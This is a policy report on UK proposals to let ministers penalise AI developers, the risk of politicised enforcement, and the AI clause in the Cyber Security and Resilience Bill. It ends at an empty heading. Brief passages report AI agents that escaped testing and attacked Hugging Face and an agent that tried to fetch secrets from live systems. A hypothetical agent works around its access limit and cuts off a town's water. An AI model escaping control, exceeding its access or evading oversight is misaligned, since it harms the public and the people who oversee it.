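# Ministerial powers to penalise AI developers: the risk of politicised enforcement and the safeguards against it

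## The proposal for ministers to penalise AI developers

In the United Kingdom, a company that breaks a regulatory rule usually answers to a regulator or a court. Parliament can also let a minister, or officials acting in the minister's name, impose a financial penalty without going to court first. In September 2024 a group of researchers and policy advisers suggested giving this power, for an interim period, to secretaries of state, the senior ministers who head departments and to whom statutes usually give powers. They could then penalise AI developers that break binding safety rules. The group also warned that enforcement could be politicised, meaning that party advantage, favour or trade bargaining might sway decisions that should rest on the law and the evidence.

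The suggestion appeared in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the policy institute founded by the former prime minister. Its six authors included Oxford academics and a former adviser to the technology secretary. Contributors included a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic and policy staff from Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, so some companies that might face the penalties took part in the consultation. According to an editor's note, neither authorship nor contribution implies agreement with every point. The idea only became a practical question in October 2026, when the government tabled an AI clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

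### The enforcement chapter of 2024

The proposal draws on experience from other sectors, where companies often ignored voluntary codes of practice that nobody monitored or enforced. It concludes that the government needs some means of intervening when the risk of harm is high enough, even if it expects to do so rarely. The possible penalties include fines, criminal penalties, delays to the wide release of a model, and the loss of government contracts or of access to resources such as UK Biobank, a large health database. According to the proposal, these would probably achieve little, because fines have limited impact on companies' behaviour and the UK would struggle to block a release worldwide on its own. It still calls for enforcement powers in the bill, to signal to developers that compliance matters and to build a case for stronger regulation later. Because the powers would serve mainly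 as a signal, it would matter a great deal which company a minister penalised and when.

The Tony Blair Institute proposed that the relevant secretaries of state could penalise AI developers for breaching legally binding requirements until existing regulators have clear duties or a new regulator exists. Ministers would act on evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI would monitor whether developers comply and report publicly, but would not enforce the requirements. Existing regulators would be the first to take over enforcement, once the government had clarified or widened their responsibilities. A regulator for "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, might follow later, either as a new body or through changes to an existing one. The Tony Blair Institute saw no clear need for it in the near term and estimated that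 setting it up would take several years.

The chapter gives very little detail about this interim power. It says the option has "some precedent" without naming any, and calls for safeguards against politicisation without describing them. It proposes no maximum penalty and no date on which the power would lapse, although it asks the government for a clear timeline for any later bill. The passage is better read as an option the group left open than as a design that could be written into a statute.

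The option also relies on another of the paper's recommendations, that AISI should become an independent arm's-length body under statute, with operational freedom and limited political control. The paper's model is the National Data Guardian, which issues guidance but has no regulatory powers, because the Information Commissioner's Office holds those. The paper also cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did and, in the paper's judgement, lost effectiveness as a result. A minister who must rely on an independent body's findings has less room to shape them. If a government took the penalty power but kept AISI inside a department, the proposal's main protection would be missing.

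The proposal leaves one difficulty unresolved. It opposes turning AISI into a regulator because AISI would then lose its position as a trusted technical body, on which its relationship with industry depends. Yet under the interim arrangement, a developer that opens its model to AISI may be helping to assemble the evidence for its own fine, even though ministers, not AISI, would impose it.

### AISI and the departments around it

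AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. Ministers told Parliament in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the new body would run evaluations, do research and set up voluntary channels for sharing information. It was not a regulator, would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe.

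The AI Security Institute's legal position has changed little. Its website describes it as a directorate of a government department, which means it has no legal existence of its own. (In October 2026 the site still named a department that the prime minister had broken up in July.) The institute has grown into a serious technical operation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical experts. But it still depends on companies' consent. On 30 November, the prime minister "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute's position as delicate because it keeps Britain in touch with American and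 Chinese work on powerful AI agents while calls for regulation grow.

The departments behind AISI have changed much more. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and, in one of his first moves, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had held AI policy since 2023. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the Cabinet. SC Magazine UK reported that cyber security went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. That department now also sponsors the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to a legal explainer on Mondaq. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, along with the unit that screens investments for national security. *Committee chair seeks answers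 on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that Dame Chi Onwurah, a senior MP, had written to ministers because the distribution of DSIT's teams "remains unconfirmed".

It is therefore unclear which secretary of state would hold a power to penalise AI developers. Narayan attends Cabinet, but he is a minister of state, one rank below a secretary of state, and he works across the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Penketh explained in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. An Act that gives a power to "the Secretary of State" usually names no department, so a prime minister can move the power in a reshuffle without asking Parliament to amend the Act. The choice matters because ministers in the two departments would face different pressures. The business secretary's job is to help companies start and grow, which is in tension with fining them. A minister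 in the Cabinet Office would be closer to AISI's expertise and to the prime minister.

AISI now sits closer to the centre of government than those writing in 2024 wanted. The UK government placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the July 2026 press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The same office houses an AI Taskforce with a remit to transform public services and unlock growth. The Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the Taskforce's security adviser.

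None of this is evidence that anyone has interfered with AISI's findings, and one episode suggests that no one has. In a letter published on 30 November 2026, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A government intent only on growth might have preferred to keep that warning private. But AISI published the letter at the request of Prime Minister Burnham, on the day he set out his plans for an international agreement on AI, so the episode does not show that AISI could publish against his wishes.

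### The AI bill that has not come

Penalties need rules to enforce, and Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". On 26 July 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the government remained committed to AI legislation and would shortly launch a consultation. According to press reports, which a Tony Blair Institute paper took as its starting point, the planned bill would make the companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

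A year later ministers were giving mixed answers. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Her reply, in *AI Security Institute* (2025), did not say yes or no, but said that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That summer Lord Vallance, then science minister, repeated Kyle's commitment to legislation word for word. By September 2025 the consultation had still not opened, as the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney complained in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). She wanted AISI to receive regulatory powers, which the 2024 paper had advised against.

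The change of prime minister did not revive the bill. At Labour's 2026 conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He reasoned that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement. Copyright owners generally enforce their rights through civil suits, so a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a claim, which is different from a prohibition on training. Copyright law also does not oblige anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report an incident, so it is hard to see it as a substitute for the 2024 bill.

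Days later, by contrast, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He pointed out that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the state created a four-person inspectorate to enforce them. This is a good argument for enforcement capacity, but it does not specifically support penalties imposed by ministers. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It did not mention an AI bill. The general safety duties that ministers were to enforce under the 2024 scheme therefore remain unwritten, and the argument about ministerial powers now concerns the cyber security bill.

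### What counts as politicisation

In this report, enforcement is politicised when considerations outside the purpose of the law influence the decision. This definition leaves a minister plenty of room for lawful judgement. Suppose an Act requires developers to report serious incidents so that the government can protect the public. The minister may fine a company less because it admitted the breach early and fixed the fault, since a penalty should be proportionate to the breach. The minister may also delay an announcement while attackers could still exploit the weakness, because national security is part of protecting the public. Both decisions serve the purpose of the Act, even though they are political in the loose sense that a politician made them and must defend them in Parliament. The minister would be politicising enforcement by dropping the case because the company had promised a data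 centre in a marginal constituency, or by pursuing it because the chief executive had mocked the prime minister.

Real cases will be less clear, partly because Parliament chooses the purpose. The Tony Blair Institute paper says that each enforcement action would have to take account of its effect on the UK as a location for AI research and innovation, and it calls for realism about geopolitics. Sparing a large investor may be lawful policy if an Act tells the minister to consider innovation, but the same decision looks improper if the Act mentions only public safety. A government that wanted room for favours could get it lawfully by asking Parliament for a long and vague list of relevant considerations. A minister may also have both a respectable and a disreputable reason for the same decision, and will give only the respectable one in the letter.

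Improper influence can make a penalty harsher or more lenient, and outsiders are much more likely to notice harshness. A company that a minister punishes unfairly has lawyers and good reason to complain. Leniency can take the form of forbearance, a decision to impose a light penalty or none despite a finding of breach. The company that benefits will keep quiet, and the public may never learn of the breach. Developers' rights of appeal therefore do little to prevent a minister from being too lenient.

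British ministers in 2026 had motives both to punish AI developers and to go easy on them. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world". Whatever the merits of that dispute, a minister can win credit by picking a fight with a famous owner. But the government also wants growth from AI, and it needs developers' goodwill if AISI is to keep testing their models. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham spoke personally to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to call the head of OpenAI. Such calls are normal while the government is only asking for cooperation, but they would raise concerns about influence if a member of the same Cabinet were deciding a penalty case against one of those companies. Because AISI's access is still voluntary, undue leniency towards the largest developers seems the more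 likely danger, though this is an inference from their bargaining position and not from any known case.

### From rule to appeal

Penalising a developer involves five steps: writing the rule, gathering evidence, deciding whether to penalise, setting the amount and hearing any appeal. Politics can influence every step, including the writing of the rule, which happens well before any breach.

The rule determines which companies have duties and what those duties are. The Tony Blair Institute's paper proposed leaving technical thresholds out of the Act and delegating them to departments, regulators and expert bodies. It discussed existing examples, including the EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training and a $100 million training cost in a Californian bill. Delegation makes sense because the technology changes so fast. However, secondary legislation usually receives less parliamentary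 scrutiny than an Act, and if only a handful of companies are near a threshold, a minister who sets it this way will know which of them a small change would exempt. The paper also suggested starting with procedural duties, such as following emerging best practice in testing, and with duties to disclose a model's capabilities and limitations to governments. A duty to follow "best practice" leaves a minister much more room for interpretation than a duty to hand over a document by a fixed date.

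AISI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Unless refusing access is itself an offence, a developer that refuses may be harder to penalise than one that cooperates fully and so gives the state the evidence to prove a breach. AISI also has to choose which models to test and what to pass on, and whoever influences those choices can prevent a case from reaching the minister.

After receiving the evidence, the minister must decide whether there was a breach and whether to act on it. Lawyers call this kind of decision quasi-judicial, meaning that it concerns a particular party's rights and that the minister should make it fairly, on the evidence and without party-political considerations. The enforcement chapter would not oblige a minister to act on AISI's evidence or to explain a refusal.

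Setting the amount of a fine gives a minister a second chance to be generous or vindictive. A minister who cannot decently drop a case can still impose a token sum. The doubts about fines raised in the proposal make the problem worse, because a fine large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds requires a very high maximum. Unless the law sets out how to calculate the fine, the minister can choose any amount up to that maximum.

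The final stage is the appeal. In a merits appeal, a court or tribunal can re-examine the facts and substitute its own penalty, whereas in judicial review a court considers only whether the minister's decision was lawful, rational and fair. The enforcement chapter mentions neither, and a statute that followed it exactly would leave a developer with only judicial review.

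## The AI powers sought in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The closest measure to the 2024 proposal to have reached Parliament is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government tabled it on 19 October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring. The amendment is far narrower than a general safety law, but it would become part of a regulatory system in which ministers can already fine companies, and its effect depends heavily on how that system works.

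### Ministers as cyber regulators

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) require organisations that run essential services to protect the computer systems behind them. The regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital services such as search engines and cloud computing. The government's *Summary of the Bill* lists power cuts, equipment failure and human error as risks alongside hacking.

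Twelve regulators, known as competent authorities, enforce these duties in their own sectors. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is responsible for digital infrastructure, and the Information Commissioner for digital services. Others are secretaries of state. The environment secretary is the competent authority for drinking water in England, and the health secretary for English health services. The transport secretary is responsible for railways and ports, and shares responsibility for aviation with the Civil Aviation Authority. The energy secretary shares responsibility for electricity with Ofgem, the energy regulator. Officials and inspectors do the daily work in these sectors, but a politician holds the legal power to penalise, alone or jointly with a regulator.

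A competent authority can demand information, inspect an organisation and order it to correct a failing. Before imposing a fine, it sends the organisation a notice of intent, which sets out the alleged breach and the proposed penalty and invites a reply. It can then impose a fine of up to £17 million without going to court, and the organisation can appeal to a tribunal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, provides the technical expertise. It receives incident reports, advises the competent authorities and publishes the framework that many of them use to assess security, but it cannot fine anyone.

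This is plausibly the precedent that the Tony Blair Institute's paper left unnamed, because ministers hold the penalty power and a separate technical body advises them. The comparison is limited because the leading AI developers, which are mostly American, can keep their products out of Britain. A water company cannot move its pipes abroad, and a hospital trust depends on the health secretary for its money, so neither can avoid its regulator. Ministers also have less experience of judging an AI model's behaviour than of judging whether a hospital has updated its software.

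### How the bill would extend the Regulations

The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The version in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the NIS Regulations to data centres, companies that manage IT for others, and companies that control when appliances draw electricity. It would not regulate AI developers as such.

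The bill could, however, reach companies further up the supply chain. A competent authority could designate a company as a "critical supplier" if an incident affecting its systems could disrupt an essential service badly enough to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The government's examples, cited in the law firm Travers Smith's guide *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, were suppliers of diagnostics to the NHS and of chemicals to water companies. Authorities that wanted to designate the same supplier would have to coordinate. Narayan, who was taking the bill through its Commons committee in February 2026, told MPs that size is an imperfect proxy for risk and that these provisions could catch smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

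The bill would also link the maximum fine to a company's size. As introduced, it set a standard maximum of £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a higher maximum of £17 million or 4% for more serious breaches. The change might mean little for a hospital trust, but for a technology company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would rise from a trivial sum to £800 million for the more serious breaches.

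Part 3 of the bill would let the secretary of state specify new activities for regulation, choose the authorities that regulate them and set the regulators' strategic priorities. According to the minister's summary in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, the secretary of state could also make new regulations on the security of regulated services and issue a code of practice. A later government might use these powers to bring more of the AI industry under the regime without a new Act, if the activity met the bill's tests. Within the five steps from rule to appeal, a politician could then shape the rule and choose the body that enforces it, even in a sector where an independent regulator sets the fines.

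### Directions for national security

Clause 43, in Part 4 of the bill, would give ministers a more direct power by letting the secretary of state issue a regulated company with a binding direction to do something or stop doing it, if the minister considered this necessary for national security and proportionate. As introduced, the bill set the maximum penalty for disobeying at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The same minister would issue the direction, decide whether the company had obeyed it and set the fine.

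This concentrates more power in one person than the 2024 proposal did, under which Parliament would have written the main duties and AISI would have supplied the evidence. The practical case for it is that the government may need a company to disconnect a system within hours during a serious attack, and an order that the company could safely ignore would be useless. But the same urgency and secrecy would also make an improper decision hard to detect. On 10 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether a parliamentary mechanism could scrutinise directions that the government had redacted on security grounds. The minister answered "Yes." Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer returned to that answer in a point of order two weeks later, after members had received a letter.

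In the summer the government moved to widen Part 4. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, tabled a new clause on "vendor-related directions", listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Lord Holmes, a peer who follows AI policy closely, said the government's amendments would create a parallel regime for high-risk vendors. According to Mondaq, he added that ministers could set up a scheme requiring companies to get Cabinet Office clearance for technology contracts before signing them. If ministers can tell essential services to avoid a particular vendor, an AI developer might lose more from an order to its customers than from a fine, and no one would have to find that the developer had broken a rule.

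Another of Lloyd's amendments would delete the words "on the Secretary of State" from the bill's overview of its powers, to match a new clause about functions under Part 4. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted a minister who is not a secretary of state, perhaps in the Cabinet Office, to be able to use these powers too. That would partly determine which minister could act against an AI developer.

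### Refusals in Parliament before October

Backbenchers tried to put AI into the bill well before the government did. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power at the Commons report stage, when the whole House can amend a bill. The text appears in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI. The amendment would have allowed regulations letting the secretary of state order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems those centres use or deploy, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Sobel called these "last-resort powers".

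His clause would have allowed ministers to create a shutdown power later through regulations, so much would have depended on what those regulations counted as an emergency and how long a shutdown could last. A fine punishes a company for a breach, whereas a minister might order a shutdown when nobody had broken any rule. If a fine has to follow a finding and a notice, a vindictive minister must justify it first, but in an emergency the same minister could shut down a rival's or critic's system and defend the decision afterwards. A minister anxious to keep an investor happy might also wait too long to order a shutdown.

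Sobel's proposal was still undecided on 3 June. MPs debated new clauses on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), but the shutdown power probably did not survive the Commons. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September peers were still calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which they would have had little reason to do if the bill already contained such powers.

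Part 4 directions might allow some of the same interventions. If a data centre is a regulated company and an AI system inside it threatens national security, a minister could perhaps order the data centre to switch the system off. Sobel's wording would also have covered operational emergencies, which need not involve a hostile state or any threat to national security.

Peers had also prepared amendments on AI for the Lords' Grand Committee. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services that the Regulations cover. In their explanatory statement, they said they wanted to find out whether the bill already included generative AI models and agents. A second Kidron amendment would have removed the exemption for small digital companies when the Information Commission or AISI judged that a company's service posed a risk out of proportion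 to its size. Others proposed statutory powers for AISI or a single regulator for cyber security.

The government rejected these ideas around the start of September. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, where one objection is enough to stop an amendment, so ministers could keep AI out of the bill without winning the argument. They generally wanted the bill to stay narrow. When presenting it to MPs, the government had called the NIS rules a targeted intervention and said "We regulate only where we must", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Mondaq reported that ministers were rejecting both the single regulator and the complaint that the bill left out too much of the economy.

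### What changed in October

Six weeks later the government had partly changed its mind. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the state could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own systems, and that the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentioned "loss of control", in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight, and promised to look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses.

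Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an AI failure, and not to the companies that built the system. The government tabled its clause seven days later, so her point about regulatory power soon needed revising. Her concern about incident reporting still matters, because requiring a water company to report what happened to it is very different from requiring a developer to open its models.

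The summer's incidents are the most plausible reason for the change. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that this is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. Ministers may also have wanted to investigate the next such case without asking a company's permission.

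### What the clause would let ministers do

Public accounts of the clause disagree about how far it reaches. Elle Smith gave the widest reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), published on the opinion site UnHerd. Smith wrote that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, and that politicians could then impose sanctions on companies that did not comply. Smith thought that a model and its developer could both come into scope as critical suppliers if an energy company or data centre used the model.

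Miller, who works at the security company HelmGuard, described the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Telecompaper's summary also refers to understanding incidents. In his speech on 12 October, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan had promised that serious AI incidents could be "properly reviewed".

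The two readings are partly compatible, since an investigator who wants to know why an agent escaped may need to inspect the company and test the model. They differ over what triggers the powers. Ministers have limited room to choose a target if they can act only after a particular kind of incident. If they can inspect any developer whose model an essential service uses, they can choose almost any large developer at almost any time, and the selection itself could become a form of pressure. Miller's reading fits the government's stated aims better, and Smith, as a critic of the clause, had reason to stress how far it could reach. However, courts and lawyers will also consider how far the wording extends, not only what ministers say they intend.

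Even the narrow trigger leaves room for argument. Miller objected that "you can't lose oversight you never had": a business that never monitored its agent might claim that the clause does not apply. At HelmGuard, he wrote, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the company's defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, the business would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. (Data centres may face a stricter rule, since the bill's definition of a data centre incident included events that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones tabled an amendment to remove those words.)

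Ministers have not clarified what the clause would cover. When MPs debated the bill after the Lords had added it, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example, and he replied that he might have to write to her. This vagueness leaves room for favouritism or hostility in enforcement.

Telecompaper reported that the detail would follow the amendment, through secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Critics of wide delegated powers dislike this approach. Until then, the size of any fine depends on which part of the bill ministers use. The maximum would be 2% or 4% for a breach under the NIS Regulations and 10% for disobeying a Part 4 direction.

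AISI is the obvious body to examine a model after an incident, and the Cabinet Office said that AISI was already working with the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving agents. That work is advisory, and AISI's voluntary access to models has proved unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine reported that AISI had only just resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. A legal power to test would help if a company were reluctant to give access. If the American government blocked access, a British minister would have to decide whether to fine a company for complying, and it would be very hard to keep trade and diplomacy out of that decision.

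Dependence on foreign models is a further reason to expect leniency. Smith argued against more regulation by citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The figures also suggest that a developer could bargain for a lighter penalty by hinting that a harsh one would put its next release in Britain at risk.

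### The clause's passage since October

Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. The Lords accepted it, and the bill returned to the Commons, where MPs debated the clause at least once, when Onwurah questioned the minister. At that stage MPs consider only the Lords' changes, so the clause never had the line-by-line committee scrutiny that the rest of the bill received in February.

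The bill had not become law by the end of November. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions apparently carried out with AI tools, the government still planned to pass it. On 1 December, the day after Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called the bill "upcoming". In the same article, Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, said the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. As Miller describes it, the bill does not go that far.

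### A hypothetical developer

Suppose an American developer called Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of £20 billion. An English water company buys its AI agent to manage pumping stations. One night the agent works around a limit on its access, shuts down several stations and leaves a town without water for a day.

The first duty falls on the water company, which must report a serious incident within 24 hours under the bill. Its competent authority is the environment secretary. Larkfield does not run an essential service, so at this point it has no duty to report unless the new clause or later regulations impose one.

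The government then wants the agent's logs and the results of Larkfield's safety tests. On Miller's reading, the clause should allow this, because people lost control of an agent and an incident followed. Larkfield's lawyers might reply that the water company never supervised the agent, so it had no control to lose. On Smith's reading, officials could also test the model themselves, whether or not the lawyers were right.

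The environment secretary could also designate Larkfield as a critical supplier, since it sells directly to a water company and a failure in its systems could cut off a town's water. Smith thought that the bill could reach developers in this way too. The case would be weaker if the water company had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy and run, because Larkfield might not know that this customer existed. Lord Ravensdale had proposed in Grand Committee that an authority should not designate a supplier solely because it serves one operator. Under his rule, Larkfield would probably have avoided designation if the water company was the only such operator it served.

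If Larkfield refused to hand over the test results and the duty to do so fell under the NIS Regulations, the environment secretary would decide whether Larkfield had broken it and how large a penalty to impose. The maximum would be £400 million at the standard rate and £800 million at the higher one. If the government instead issued a national security direction and Larkfield ignored it, the maximum would be £2 billion. The environment secretary could ask the NCSC about the security failure and AISI about the model, but would not have to consult AISI, because the 2018 Regulations predate it and give it no role.

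By then Larkfield may be negotiating with the business secretary over a new data centre. The environment secretary could still impose the fine, choose a small one or accept a promise to cooperate next time. A large fine would lead to a formal notice, a written decision and very likely an appeal, giving outsiders something to examine. If the minister accepted the promise instead, the NIS Regulations would not require anyone to publish the reasons.

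## Arguments for and against a minister as the decision-maker

The environment secretary in the Larkfield example could settle the case in return for a promise, without telling anyone why. There are still reasons to leave such decisions to a politician, and a few of them would apply even if Parliament created an AI regulator.

### Accountability for risk

Most people who live with the risks of advanced AI had no say in accepting them. How much risk is tolerable depends on a society's values as well as on test results, so technical experts have no special authority to settle it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, takes this position in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). It concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to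 Parliament.

Companies currently make most of those decisions. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. If AISI disagrees with a company's assessment, it cannot make the company act. The committee identified ten gaps of this kind, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a statutory right to test models. Its report includes a section on a "power to stop", which would allow the deployment of an unsafe system to be restricted or halted.

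The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, to hold that power instead of ministers. It also called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Ministers would set the limits, AISI would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service already in use. The most prominent recent version of the accountability argument therefore supports ministerial control of the rules but not of their enforcement.

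For most penalties, that division seems right. Ministers set the national speed limit, but that does not mean the transport secretary should choose which drivers to fine. Whether a developer reported an incident on time is a question of fact, and a minister has no better claim to answer it than an official. Some enforcement decisions, however, involve a new choice about risk. Suspending a model that hospitals use to read scans would remove one danger and create another, and voters might reasonably want someone they elected to answer for the result. Accountability is therefore a better argument for ministerial control of stop orders than of fines.

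How much accountability Parliament gets in practice also matters. MPs can question a minister about a fine, but a select committee can also question the head of a regulator. MPs can ask about a decision not to penalise a developer only if they know that a breach occurred. And dividing AI responsibilities between departments makes it harder to know whom to ask. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AI regulation would go to the enlarged business department, while AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The select committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* scrutinises the business department, so a penalty based on AISI's evidence could fall within the remits of two committees.

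### Speed while there is no regulator

The Tony Blair Institute offered ministerial penalties as a stopgap because a new regulator would take several years to set up. A secretary of state already has a department, lawyers and a budget. Waiting has costs as well. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that "wait and see" had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action". The examples included young people whose job applications AI systems reject without the applicants knowing. (Fining the developer of a frontier model would do little for those applicants, whose complaint is mainly against employers and recruitment software.)

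Ministers can be slow too. They would need an Act to give them the power, regulations to specify the duties and investigators to establish the facts. The AI clause tabled in October still needs secondary legislation. Departments are not always more stable than new regulators. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. It also cites industry estimates of about six months lost to the July reorganisation.

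Speed also matters less for a penalty than for an order to stop. An attack may leave only hours to order a developer to stop, but a fine can wait for a notice, a reply and a decision, whoever imposes it. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument for an emergency power with a narrow trigger than for a general power to fine.

Another weakness of the argument from delay is that ministers can repeat it every year that they put off setting up a regulator. The estimate of "several years" dates from September 2024, and by late 2026 nobody had begun setting one up. If the government had started when the paper appeared, the interim period might by now be nearing its end.

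### Secret intelligence

A minister can see intelligence that most regulators cannot. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited a warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. Suppose Larkfield reports the theft of model files as a minor incident, but the intelligence agencies know that a hostile state is already using them. A regulator without that intelligence might set the fine far too low.

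But the agencies could share intelligence with a few cleared officials at a regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre already advises Ofcom. Intelligence is also more useful for judging how dangerous a breach was than for establishing that it happened. In the Larkfield case, an investigator would have to show that the company broke a duty to protect its files or to describe the theft accurately, and most of that evidence would come from the company's own records.

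A company cannot answer evidence it cannot see, and a minister who lets a company off can hint at security reasons that nobody outside government can check. There is a reasonable case for ministers to keep the power to issue national security directions, where intelligence may be the whole basis of the decision, but fines for ordinary breaches rarely depend on intelligence.

### Keeping AISI out of punishment

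AISI learns a great deal because developers voluntarily give it access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In May, a government reply to MPs, recorded by Westminster Brief, said AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. A developer that expected AISI to fine it would have reason to share less, and its engineers might stop telling AISI which tests had worried them.

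Those are good reasons not to give AISI the power to fine, and they count against ControlAI's proposal to turn AISI into a regulator. But they barely support giving the power to a minister, because any other body would also spare AISI the job of punishing developers. A separate regulator might even reassure developers more than a minister would, since AISI is part of the Cabinet Office and a minister there could be fining companies on the advice of colleagues.

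Developers' voluntary cooperation may matter less once the law requires them to allow testing. A legal right to test would give evaluators access to the model, though they would still benefit from an engineer explaining where to look. Keeping AISI separate from punishment seems sensible even with statutory access, but Parliament can do that without making a minister the decision-maker.

### The minister's other dealings with the same companies

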